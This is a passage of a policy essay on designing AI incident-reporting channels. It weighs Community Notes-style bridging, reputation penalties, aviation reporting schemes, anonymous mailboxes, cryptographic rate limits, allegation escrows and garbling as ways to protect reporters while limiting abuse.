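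Most notes never appear. Truong and colleagues cite research covering January 2021 to January 2025, in which 8.3% of submitted notes reached Helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports a share of 10.85% in June 2026, but counts only notes with at least five ratings. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, since many notes may be poor or unnecessary. But Truong and colleagues also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

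Estimates of the delay depend on where the measurement starts. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note. For health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and a further 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict. An incident report is already written when it arrives, so the 7.2-hour figure is more relevant. A seven-hour wait would hardly matter for an entry in a public archive, but it could be disastrous for an urgent report, such as the one about the misread idiom.

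The notes that do appear seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. In an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter randomly withheld notes from some users. Those who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts than those who did not. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrived after 48 hours.

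Wojcik and colleagues also compared bridging with a simple rule that showed notes approved by 84% of raters. In a survey, people who saw notes chosen by the simple rule were 22% less likely than others to agree with the misleading post, compared with 41% for notes chosen by bridging. The researchers, who worked at Twitter, used this survey to choose their algorithm, so the 41% may be too high. In a later survey, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, but that survey did not include the simple rule for comparison.

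In a simulation by Truong and colleagues with only honest raters and a realistic number of ratings, the algorithm hid more than 40% of helpful notes in every scenario. In a second simulation, where 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it hid only 1.3%. The two simulations also differed in how widely the notes varied in quality, but the contrast suggests that a shortage of ratings causes many of the false rejections.

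### Coordinated raters and AI-written notes

Bridging makes it harder for one camp to get a note shown, but easier to block one. In the simulation, when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, even without coordinating, all of the helpful notes stayed hidden and every note that appeared was unhelpful. When there were fewer of these bad raters, the algorithm mostly identified and removed them because they disagreed with the consensus, but above that level there were enough of them to change the consensus.

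These saboteurs are simulated, and real ones may be less persistent, but people do try to sabotage notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to reject a note correcting one of its claims. The note had become Helpful within about three hours and lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers were responsible. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings arrive.

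Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify another weakness. The algorithm places a new rater near the middle of the viewpoint line until it has enough ratings to estimate their position. Approval from an apparently neutral rater counts more towards the note term than approval from a partisan, so new accounts can have too much influence. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose past ratings tracked notes' estimated quality after allowing for viewpoint. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less.

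Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to submit AI-written notes, although people still do the rating. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that a year later the number of notes becoming Helpful each day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, the largest AI writer produced 52% of Helpful notes, but its notes received 22% of all ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a different AI writer, found that the writer's notes were less likely than human notes to become Helpful, but also less likely to become Not Helpful (1.12% against 4.13%).

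Because of AI, the number of notes has grown much faster than the number of raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%. Total ratings therefore rose only about 3%.

X uses a quota to limit mass submissions of AI-written notes. An AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its success rate, the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An incident channel could adopt this quota without bridging. Someone who sends reports in bulk could then earn a higher limit only by checking them first.

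### Contributor scores as a reputation penalty

Community Notes also rates its raters, which adds a reputation penalty much like HackerOne's. An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as

rater score = (*s* − 10*h*) ÷ *t*

where *t* is the number of the person's early ratings on notes that later became Helpful or Not Helpful, *s* is how many of those ratings matched the final label, and *h* is the number of notes they marked Helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. If the score is below 0.66, the person's ratings don't count in the final round of scoring. Someone who matched the label on 24 of 30 notes scores 0.80. If they also approved one abusive note, their score drops to 0.47.

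Under this version, writers' ratings count only if they have written at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Alimohammadi and colleagues add that writers can't submit new notes if at least three of their last five were Not Helpful.

These rules remove careless and hostile raters, but they also give honest raters a reason to guess what others will think. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for this effect after September 2022, when the platform began requiring people's ratings to agree with notes' final labels before they could write notes. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings. The share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage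 points relative to other raters.

This pattern could reflect a chilling effect, but the platform also relaxed its definition of Helpful at around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, so new arrivals can't explain the whole change. The study is still better evidence that minority raters changed their behaviour than that the penalty caused the change.

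Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their viewpoint and leniency, even if they regularly disagree with the majority. In tests on past data, this weighting reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%. It would protect consistent dissenters, but it could also give more weight to saboteurs whose ratings are highly predictable.

### What raters can and can't judge

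It is unclear whether any AI incident channel has tried bridging. The evidence from Community Notes concerns a much easier task than judging incident reports, because a note corrects a public post and can link to a public source. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that a rater found a note helpful.

The engineer has no such link. Showing raters the test log would endanger the engineer. Without it, raters could only vote on whether an anonymous accusation sounds plausible, so their ratings would mostly measure how much they trust AI companies.

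Anyone could follow the steps in the hostile rival's report and confirm that the shopping assistant reveals customers' orders, but a thief could use the same steps to get those orders. The company therefore has to fix the flaw before a crowd can safely see the evidence, and by then the crowd's opinion is of little use.

Rating also saves less time than it seems to. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for a Helpful note at ten ratings. At that rate, the mass sender's 400 reports would need 4,000 ratings. If each took one minute, volunteers would spend 67 hours on them, compared with the 133 hours staff would need to read them properly, and a one-minute glance can't establish whether a flaw is real.

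### Disagreement and ignorance

A report can get little support because people have considered it and disagree, or because too few of them know enough to judge. Disagreement is a reason for caution about the claim, but a shortage of informed raters isn't evidence of whether it is true. Lack of knowledge or interest seems to be common on Community Notes, where Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

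The report from the woman whose health chatbot misreads an idiom could also fail because people who don't speak her language rate it from a translation. Suppose 12 speakers of her language rate the report, six from each camp, and all approve. Another 30 people, 15 from each camp, read a translation in which the chatbot seems to give harmless advice about sleep. Two of them approve, one from each camp, and 28 reject it. With a global mean of 0.2, the note term is 0.13, so the report fails. If those 30 people had been able to choose "I can't judge this" and had all done so, and the algorithm had treated those answers as missing, the note term would have been 0.79 and the report would have passed easily.

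A channel could therefore offer that option and ask raters what they know about the subject. Together, their answers would often show what had gone wrong.

| Pattern of ratings | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Informed raters are divided | Disagreement | Record both views and seek more evidence |
| Hardly anyone rates the report | Ignorance or lack of interest | Have staff read it |
| Most people can't judge, but the few who can approve | Ignorance | Send it quickly to somebody with the relevant knowledge |
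| People without relevant knowledge reject it | Ignorance that looks like disagreement | Exclude those ratings and find better-informed raters |

Raters would not always admit what they don't know, and a dishonest one could claim to speak the language. Staff could check by asking a few questions in it, but for a language with 40,000 speakers, they might first have to find someone to write the questions.

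### Whether bridging fails small groups

One objection to requiring broad support is that the system will ignore a harm known mainly to one group, because reports of it can't win support elsewhere. Results for small languages in X's Community Notes only partly support this. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of Greek notes reached Helpful status, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. But Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall median. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.68%, which is not clearly different from the overall share. Of the ten languages they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall share after this adjustment.

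The adjustment may overcorrect, because notes attract more ratings once people can see them. Still, it suggests that Greek speakers' main problem was a shortage of raters and that the bridging rule did not put their notes at much of a disadvantage. Greek speakers differ politically, so a note can win support from both political camps among Greek-speaking raters alone.

Much smaller groups are less likely to achieve this. Greek has roughly 13 million speakers, but only 1,921 Greek notes had enough ratings to score. At the same rate, a language with 40,000 speakers would have about six such notes.

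A group may also differ from everyone else in a way that the viewpoint line doesn't capture. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint lines instead of one. The first line separated left from right, and they interpreted the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, but a third reduced it by only another 0.3%.

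They then looked at notes that barely divided people politically and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second line, but only 11.7% of the most divisive. A rule based only on politics can't distinguish the divisive notes that are generally weak from those with strong support among people who distrust institutions. But some of these notes may be worse than the others, and they had low note terms in the two-line model as well, so adding a line wouldn't get them published unless X also changed its rule.

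Adding more lines would do little for the smallest groups, because the algorithm chooses the lines that best predict all ratings. If 100 speakers of a small language each rated 20 notes, they would supply one rating in 106,000, so even a line that described their experience perfectly would hardly improve the overall prediction. Goyal and colleagues also warn that extra lines can pick up noise, because a typical person rates fewer than 1% of all notes.

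Bridging can also protect a minority. If the minority is large enough to form one of the camps, the majority can't publish a false accusation against it just by outvoting it. But the same need for agreement between camps keeps content from being published on the subjects where people are most divided. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes across 13 countries and concluded that Community Notes under-moderates polarising content for this reason, including around four recent elections. Reports that an AI system is politically biased would probably go unpublished too.

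### Uses that don't exclude anyone

Bridging is better suited to judging a public summary than the report behind it. In the Cathedral dispute, outsiders couldn't establish how serious the intrusion was, but they could compare a summary with what both companies had said in public. A database's editors could ask security researchers, AI company employees and critics of the industry whether the summary was fair. If all three groups approved, readers would have good reason to trust it as an account of the dispute, though not as a verdict on who was right.

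Raters could also help classify incidents that journalists have already covered, such as by judging whether an AI system contributed to the harm. In these cases, all the evidence is public, nobody's identity is at risk, and a day's delay does little damage.

A third use is to order the queue. Staff would read the reports with the broadest support first but eventually read the others. They could reserve part of each day for unpopular reports, as for newcomers' reports. Urgent reports should again bypass the queue. Confidential reports should also bypass it, because raters can't see their evidence.

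### Lower thresholds and Polis

Andreou and Sirivianos advise against helping small groups on Community Notes by accepting a lower score or fewer ratings from them. Their adjusted figures suggest that small languages need more raters, and a coordinated group is cheapest to assemble where few honest people vote. If five approvals were enough, a company could promote a false report about a competitor with five accounts, which would cost $250 at $50 each.

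Andreou and Sirivianos prefer to recruit more raters in those languages, and suggest machine translation could also let other people help. Recruitment would help the woman with the idiom if the channel could find other speakers, but translation would not help her.

Polis is an open-source tool for public consultation that Taiwan has used for digital policy. Participants post short comments and vote on one another's. As Ovadya and Thorburn explain, the software groups people by how they vote and shows how much support each comment has in every group. Polis then promotes comments with high *group-informed consensus*, or agreement across all the groups, which it calculates by multiplying the groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing.

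Suppose there are three groups of 1,000, 300 and 30 people:

| Comment | Large group | Medium group | Small group | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with the two larger groups | 90% | 90% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Moderately popular with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.22 |
| Popular only with the small group | 20% | 20% | 95% | 0.04 |

Group-informed consensus gives the 30 people in the small group something close to a veto over a comment that nearly everyone else supports. This is valuable in a consultation, where the majority might otherwise impose a policy on them. But the same multiplication ranks their own concern last, and a person reporting an unfamiliar harm needs to get attention without needing others to agree.

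The veto can also be abused. Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so people who coordinated their votes might become a separate group and block whatever they disliked. An honest minority too small or too varied to form a group would have no veto.

An incident channel could reverse the bridging rule just for choosing which reports staff read. Staff would read any report that at least one group strongly supported, even if every other group rejected it. Fake groups would exploit this too, but they would gain much less than from a lower threshold for publication. At 20 minutes per report, 30 fake referrals a week would take staff ten hours, and none would be published unless somebody had checked it.

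## Protecting a reporter's identity while limiting abuse

A suspension, a reputation score or a limit of three open reports works only if the channel can recognise a returning sender. But anything that helps it do so may also help an employer identify the sender, and the engineer with the test log could lose their career as a result.

To enforce a penalty or a limit, staff need to know that the same person sent two reports, but not who that person is.

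### Who learns the name

Wei and Heim classify reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous, depending on who has access to the reporter's identity. A fourth option is a pseudonymous system, in which reporters use a lasting alias.

| Arrangement | Who knows the name | Can staff link one person's reports? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The recipient, and possibly the public | Yes | Anyone can retaliate |
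| Confidential | A few people who promise secrecy | Yes, while they keep the name | A leak, a court order or a dishonest employee |
| Pseudonymous | Nobody, unless the sender reveals it | Yes | Clues build up under one alias |
| Anonymous | Nobody | No | Staff can't limit or penalise repeat senders |

A reporter who uses the same alias for several reports becomes easier to identify. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees, and each report contains an unrelated detail that fits one employee in ten, such as a team, an office or a late shift. Three reports under one alias would narrow the suspects from 3,000 to three, whereas each report would leave 300 suspects if nobody could link them.

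### Why US pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

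The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Reynard, a director of the scheme's successor, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation remained wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space agency, to receive the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

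A report goes through these steps, according to Reynard and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. The sender puts their name and contact details on a detachable part of the form, the identification strip.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the sender to clarify something.
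4. Staff stamp the strip with the date and return it to the sender as proof of filing.
5. They remove the names of people and companies, along with aircraft numbers.
6. They add selected reports to a public database, merging those about the same event, and destroy the originals.

NASA staff know a reporter's name only while they might need to ask them a question. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA also bars its analysts from having continuing jobs with the FAA or airlines.

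Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the sender, it can't tell whether the next report comes from the same person, so it can't keep a reputation score. It needs such a score less than most channels do, because it punishes nobody and a liar therefore gains little from a false accusation. To check a report, analysts may contact only its sender, and they pass hazards on as allegations for others to investigate. Most senders are also aviation workers describing events they took part in, whereas anyone could report to an AI portal open to the public.

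### What the immunity covers

Reynard distinguishes two protections. *Use immunity* means that the FAA can't use the report as evidence. *Transactional immunity* means that the sender escapes a penalty in exchange for reporting. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and files a report, but the FAA learns of the flight from radar. It can still find that the pilot broke the rules. It will waive the fine or suspension if:

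- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme. Reynard also thinks a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

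The waiver gives people little reason to invent incidents, because it helps a reporter only if the FAA discovers a real violation from another source. In the Hamburg experiment, by contrast, employees could gain protection by reporting wrongdoing that never happened. However, the waiver does give pilots a reason to describe a deliberate violation as an accident.

This design would help the engineer less than it helps pilots. The waiver covers penalties from the FAA, not dismissal by an employer, and a pilot who admits a mistake has less to fear from managers than an engineer who accuses them. Confidentiality also doesn't extend to reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. An AI channel that copied this rule would give the authorities the name of an employee who reported that a chatbot had contributed to a death.

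### What the number of reports shows

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, when it received 106,087 in all. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

These figures overstate how many people choose to write to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expects up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines forward 107,100 from their own reporting programmes. Only 18,900, or 15%, come directly from individuals. Most people whose reports are forwarded have already trusted their employer's programme with the same information. NASA can process the reports for about $3 million a year, or $24 each, partly because it doesn't investigate the incidents.

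The contrast with the FAA's own scheme suggests that an independent recipient matters, but the comparison is weak because that scheme lasted less than a year. Secrecy also has to continue after agencies share what they have learned. In October 2026 the FAA exempted from most public records requests the safety information that companies and other groups volunteer through a separate government–industry partnership. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover intentional falsification or reckless conduct, so it removes secrecy for proven bad faith but not for mistakes.

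### Europe's aviation rules

The European Union lets aviation regulators receive reports themselves but restricts what they can do with them. *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, guidance on a 2014 law from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that authorities may not record the names of reporters, or of anyone a report mentions, in their databases. If a government learns of an inadvertent violation only from a report, it can't start proceedings unless national criminal law requires them. The protection doesn't apply to wilful misconduct or to a severe and obvious disregard of risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

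Annual reports in the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, according to an evaluation by the European Commission (2021). Growth in air traffic would not fully explain this increase. But the law also widened the range of events that people must report, so we can't attribute the increase to better protection of reporters.

Enforcement was weaker than the text of the law. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) identified 11 member states that had failed to appoint a body to protect reporters. At an industry workshop, only four of 31 participants knew whether their country had one, and such a body can't do much to reassure frightened employees who don't know it exists.

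### Anonymous mailboxes

NASA can telephone a sender because it briefly knows their name. News organisations that run SecureDrop, a system maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, can converse with a sender without knowing their name. The sender opens the site in Tor Browser, which hides their internet address by passing the connection through several relays. SecureDrop gives them a random codename of several words. They upload a message and later enter the codename to read the reply. GlobaLeaks, open-source whistleblowing software used by many public bodies and companies, gives senders a numeric receipt that works the same way.

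Two-way contact would help the engineer a great deal, because staff could ask for the date and title of the internal test without asking for the log itself, then decide which authority could demand the log from the company. The engineer would have to keep checking the mailbox, preferably on a personal device away from the office network. If they lost the codename, they could not continue the conversation.

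An anonymous mailbox links messages within one case, so staff can limit how often its owner writes, but they can't stop the owner from opening another. The sender of 400 machine-written reports could use a new codename for each one. Requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before each report would hardly help, because at 30 seconds per puzzle the whole batch would take less than three and a half hours of computing. The operator therefore needs either enough staff to read the junk or some other way to limit how many reports each person sends.

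### Counting reports without learning names

Cryptography offers a way to limit how many reports each person files without revealing who filed them. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), by the computer scientist David Chaum, describes how somebody could sign a token without seeing it. One organisation, the issuer, could check people's identities and give each person three tokens a month. A separate reporting channel would accept one report per token. In an example with very small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps a third number, 17, secret.

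1. The sender's software picks a random token, 13, and a secret blinding number, 2. It multiplies 13 by 2³ to get 104, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 5.
2. The sender proves their identity to the issuer and submits the 5.
3. The issuer raises 5 to its secret power, 17, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. This is its signature on the disguised token.
4. The software divides 14 by the blinding number to get 7, a valid signature on the original token.
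5. The sender later gives the channel the report with the numbers 13 and 7. The channel calculates 7³, which is 343, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 13. The match proves that the issuer signed the token.
6. The channel adds 13 to a list of used tokens and will not accept it again.

The issuer saw 5 and 14, while the channel receives 13 and 7. They can't link the two pairs even by comparing records, because a different blinding number would have turned another token into the same 5. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add other safeguards. Privacy Pass, an internet standard completed in 2024, uses related methods to let websites check that a visitor is probably a person without tracking them.

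With three tokens a month, the mass sender would need more than 11 years to submit 400 reports. The engineer would need one token. However, the strength of the limit depends on how well the issuer checks identities, because somebody who can obtain 50 identities can obtain 150 tokens a month.

Another design exposes people who exceed the limit. Developers in the Ethereum cryptocurrency community built a version called the Rate-Limiting Nullifier. Each member has a secret number, and the software uses it to create a new straight line for each period. The secret is the line's height at zero, and each report reveals one other point on the line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 4. The first report might reveal a height of 15 at position 2. Many lines pass through that point, so the secret is safe. A second report in the same period might reveal a height of 27 at position 5. Anyone can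 then work out that the line rose by 12 over three positions, so its slope is 4 and its height at zero is 15 − (2 × 4) = 7. The channel can then expel the member and link all their past reports.

This is a severe penalty for an honest person who notices an error and sends a corrected report an hour later. Simply refusing the second report would be safer for a channel used by frightened employees.

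Staff can also block bad-faith reporters without learning who they are. Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith proposed a way to do this in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007). Each report carries a scrambled ticket made with the sender's secret. If staff find that a report contains a forged log, they put its ticket on a public blocklist. Before filing again, every sender must supply a zero-knowledge proof that their secret produced none of the blocked tickets. The proof shows staff that the sender isn't blocked and reveals nothing else. It takes longer as the blocklist grows, and it doesn't correct a wrong decision to block someone.

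### Proving membership

The engineer's report would be more credible if they could show that they work at the company. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced the *ring signature* for a similar case, a cabinet member who wants to leak to a journalist. Each cabinet member has a public key, which anyone can see, and a matching private key. The leaker signs the message using their own private key and everyone else's public keys. The journalist can verify that someone in the cabinet signed it, but can't tell who. The other members don't need to cooperate or even know.

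The method needs a published list of keys for everyone in the group. If only 12 of a company's 3,000 employees had keys, a signature would narrow the suspects to 12. A company or union could avoid that by issuing keys to all staff when they join. Timing can also identify a reporter. An engineer who collects a token at 9.00 and uses it at 9.05 may be the only person active at both times, so the software should collect tokens routinely, whether or not anyone plans to report.

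These measures would not suit the woman whose health chatbot misread an idiom if she had to install special software or show a passport to a token issuer. A channel could offer tokens as a faster route and keep an ordinary form for everyone else, limiting how many reports from the form staff read each day. If the mass sender filled that queue, staff would have to choose reports from it at random or by the severity of the claim, so that arriving first gave no advantage.

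### Allegation escrows

Some people would give their name if they knew someone else had made the same allegation. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ayres and Unkovic proposed that a person deposit a sealed allegation with a trusted intermediary, who releases it only if a second person makes a matching one. Callisto, a US non-profit, applied the idea to sexual assault on university campuses. Survivors could record what had happened and ask the system to act only if somebody else named the same perpetrator.

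An escrow removes the cost of going first. It also produces better evidence than two public accusations, because each person writes their account before learning of the other's. But it depends heavily on how many people know about the problem. If each witness has a 30% chance of making a deposit, the chance of at least two deposits is:

| Witnesses | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 9% |
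| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 99% |

The escrow doesn't help the first witness if nobody else comes forward. Six people, including the engineer, have seen the test log. If the engineer makes a deposit and each of the other five has a 10% chance of doing the same, there is a 59% chance that none of them will. The report then stays sealed while the public uses a dangerous model. The escrow could also make matters worse if the engineer feels they have done their duty and stops looking for another route.

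Matching reports is harder for AI failures than for assaults by a named person. One speaker of a small language might describe an error as "bad advice about sleep", while another describes the same error as "ignored a suicide threat". Software comparing the words could miss the connection, and a person making the comparison would have to read both sealed reports.

Escrows are also open to abuse. Someone with two accounts can create a false match. A manager who suspects an employee has made a deposit could submit a fake allegation to see whether it triggers a release. Membership credentials would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the manager. The intermediary could reduce the harm by sending matched reports only to a regulator and waiting before telling either depositor.

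An escrow for AI incident reports would need a way to handle urgent cases that can't wait for a match. Depositors could choose a date on which the intermediary would release their report even without a match. If a report describes a risk to life, someone at the intermediary should read it immediately and discuss other options with the depositor.

### Garbling

Keeping a reporter's identity secret may not be enough if the employer can see the response to the report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). If a regulator inspects a company only after receiving a report, an inspection reveals that somebody reported. A manager can then threaten to punish a suspected employee whenever an inspector arrives. If only one employee could have made the report, anonymity doesn't protect them.

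Their solution is for the regulator to act sometimes when it has received nothing. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the employee will report. If inspections follow only reports, an inspection makes the manager certain. If the regulator also inspects 20% of the time without a report, the probability that the employee reported is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 36%

If the regulator also carries out inspections that no report prompted, an employer that punishes the employee after every inspection will usually be punishing someone who kept quiet. This makes the threat more of a burden to carry out and gives the employee less reason to stay silent. The regulator has to spend resources on the extra inspections, although some of them may find problems anyway.

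*Garbling* can also protect the records themselves. Suppose 1,000 employees answer a yes/no question about whether a manager has threatened them. Sixty say yes and 940 say no, and software changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". The records then contain about 248 yeses, of which only 60 are real. An employee whose record says yes can truthfully point out that the computer may have written it. Researchers can still recover the total. If *r* is the recorded share of yeses and *p* is the real share, then

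*p* = (*r* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = (0.248 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 6%

Changing some answers at random makes the estimate less precise. The number changed varies by chance, so the estimate in this example would usually fall between about 30 and 90 real yeses instead of exactly 60.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath tested the method with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by telephone and randomly varied how they asked about harassment by managers. Some workers answered directly, while others learned that the system would automatically record a random share of answers as complaints. The researchers corrected for these extra complaints before comparing the groups.

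| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Estimated rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

The researchers also tried building rapport with workers and not recording which team each worker belonged to, but neither produced a statistically significant increase in reporting. Leaving out an identifying detail seems to have reassured workers less than keeping a record that couldn't prove anything.

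Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that fear of exposure hides true complaints, but it isn't conclusive because nobody could check the individual answers. All three rates rose by between four and five percentage points. That could be because much the same group of frightened workers began to answer honestly, or because a few people misunderstood the procedure and said yes to everything.

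Garbling suits a survey of AI company employees better than a public incident form, because a computer can change a "no" to a "yes" but can't plausibly invent a detailed account of a weapons test and attribute it to a random engineer. A regulator could instead protect a reporter by requesting safety test logs from every large developer each quarter, so that managers couldn't tell whether a report had prompted the request.

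### Identity checks

HackerOne, a commercial platform, requires people to verify their identity before they can report to a programme that pays rewards, but not before they report to its unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes. Verification doesn't give anyone more trial reports.

It makes sense to require identity checks for paid programmes but not for unpaid ones. A person who wants money usually has to give payment details anyway, and rewards attract people who rotate accounts. An identity check would reduce the mass sender's 130 accounts to one, unless they could borrow or buy other people's documents. The hostile rival would lose little by complying. Without the check, unpaid programmes stay open to people who only want to warn the company.

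The company that sets up a programme chooses whether it pays for reports. If the company runs only a paid programme that verifies identity before accepting reports, someone who needs to hide their name has to report elsewhere, even if they don't want the reward. A platform could instead let people file without verification and check their identity only when they claim payment. That would protect anonymous warnings but bring in more junk from people hoping to be paid. Under either rule, the platform should store identity documents separately from reports and show the company only a username.

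### Whether anonymous reports are less accurate

There is little evidence that anonymous reports are less accurate than named ones, although anonymous senders have less to lose by lying. Yearly comparisons from Navex, which runs reporting systems for companies, show that companies generally confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. That may be because investigators couldn't ask anonymous senders for details, not because more of their reports were false. If 60% of each kind were true, and investigators could confirm 80% of the true named reports but only 50% of the true anonymous ones, they would confirm 48% of all named reports and 30% of all anonymous ones.

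In the study of wikis that began requiring accounts, 14% of the edits that disappeared on a typical wiki were bad, compared with about 2% of those that remained. Contributions without an account may therefore have been worse on average. But accounts could be pseudonymous, so the comparison is as much about the effort of registering as about anonymity.

ASRS reports can't settle the question because analysts don't verify them. Reynard wrote in the mid-1990s that more than 70% of the reports contained an admission of human error. People seldom falsely admit to mistakes, so these admissions are probably more reliable than accusations against others.

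A fair test of whether anonymity affects the quality of reports would offer anonymity to a random half of senders, let both groups answer follow-up questions through a mailbox, and have reviewers judge the evidence without knowing who had given a name. Until someone runs such a test, a channel has better reason to ask anonymous senders for more detail than to reject their reports.

### Details that reveal the sender

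Hiding the sender's name or encrypting the delivery route doesn't help if the report contains something only a few people knew. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), mailed a secret document to the news site The Intercept. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the site from her work computer.

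European aviation authorities have a milder version of the same problem. The European Commission found that readers could still infer who was involved in an incident from its circumstances, especially in small organisations. Staff also occasionally entered personal details in the central database by mistake.

Reports about AI agents may be especially revealing. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about what a report of a security incident involving an agent should include. The list covers message histories, the agent's memory, connected systems and logs of its actions. Investigators need these records to reconstruct a failure that developed over many steps, but the records can contain names, internal projects and access rights. The experts warned about data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems, which would hold a valuable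 collection of such records.

If an anonymous user quotes a conversation word for word, the AI company may be able to search its logs and find the account that produced it in seconds. Paraphrasing makes the match harder but may also prevent staff from reproducing the failure.

An independent intake body can sometimes avoid this choice. For the report about the misread idiom, the body's staff could type the phrase into the chatbot from their own account and send the company that conversation instead of the woman's. They can't do this for the engineer, because the test took place inside the company. They could still leave the log's title, date and wording out of anything they sent to the managers. They could also ask a regulator to request a whole year's test results, which would include the dangerous one.

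## Accepting every report and filtering in aggregate

A channel could instead accept every report, treat none as proven, and look for patterns. A single report of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice may be a lie or a misunderstanding. If 100 unconnected people describe the same failure, and users of other chatbots rarely do, the operator has good reason to investigate even before confirming any single report.

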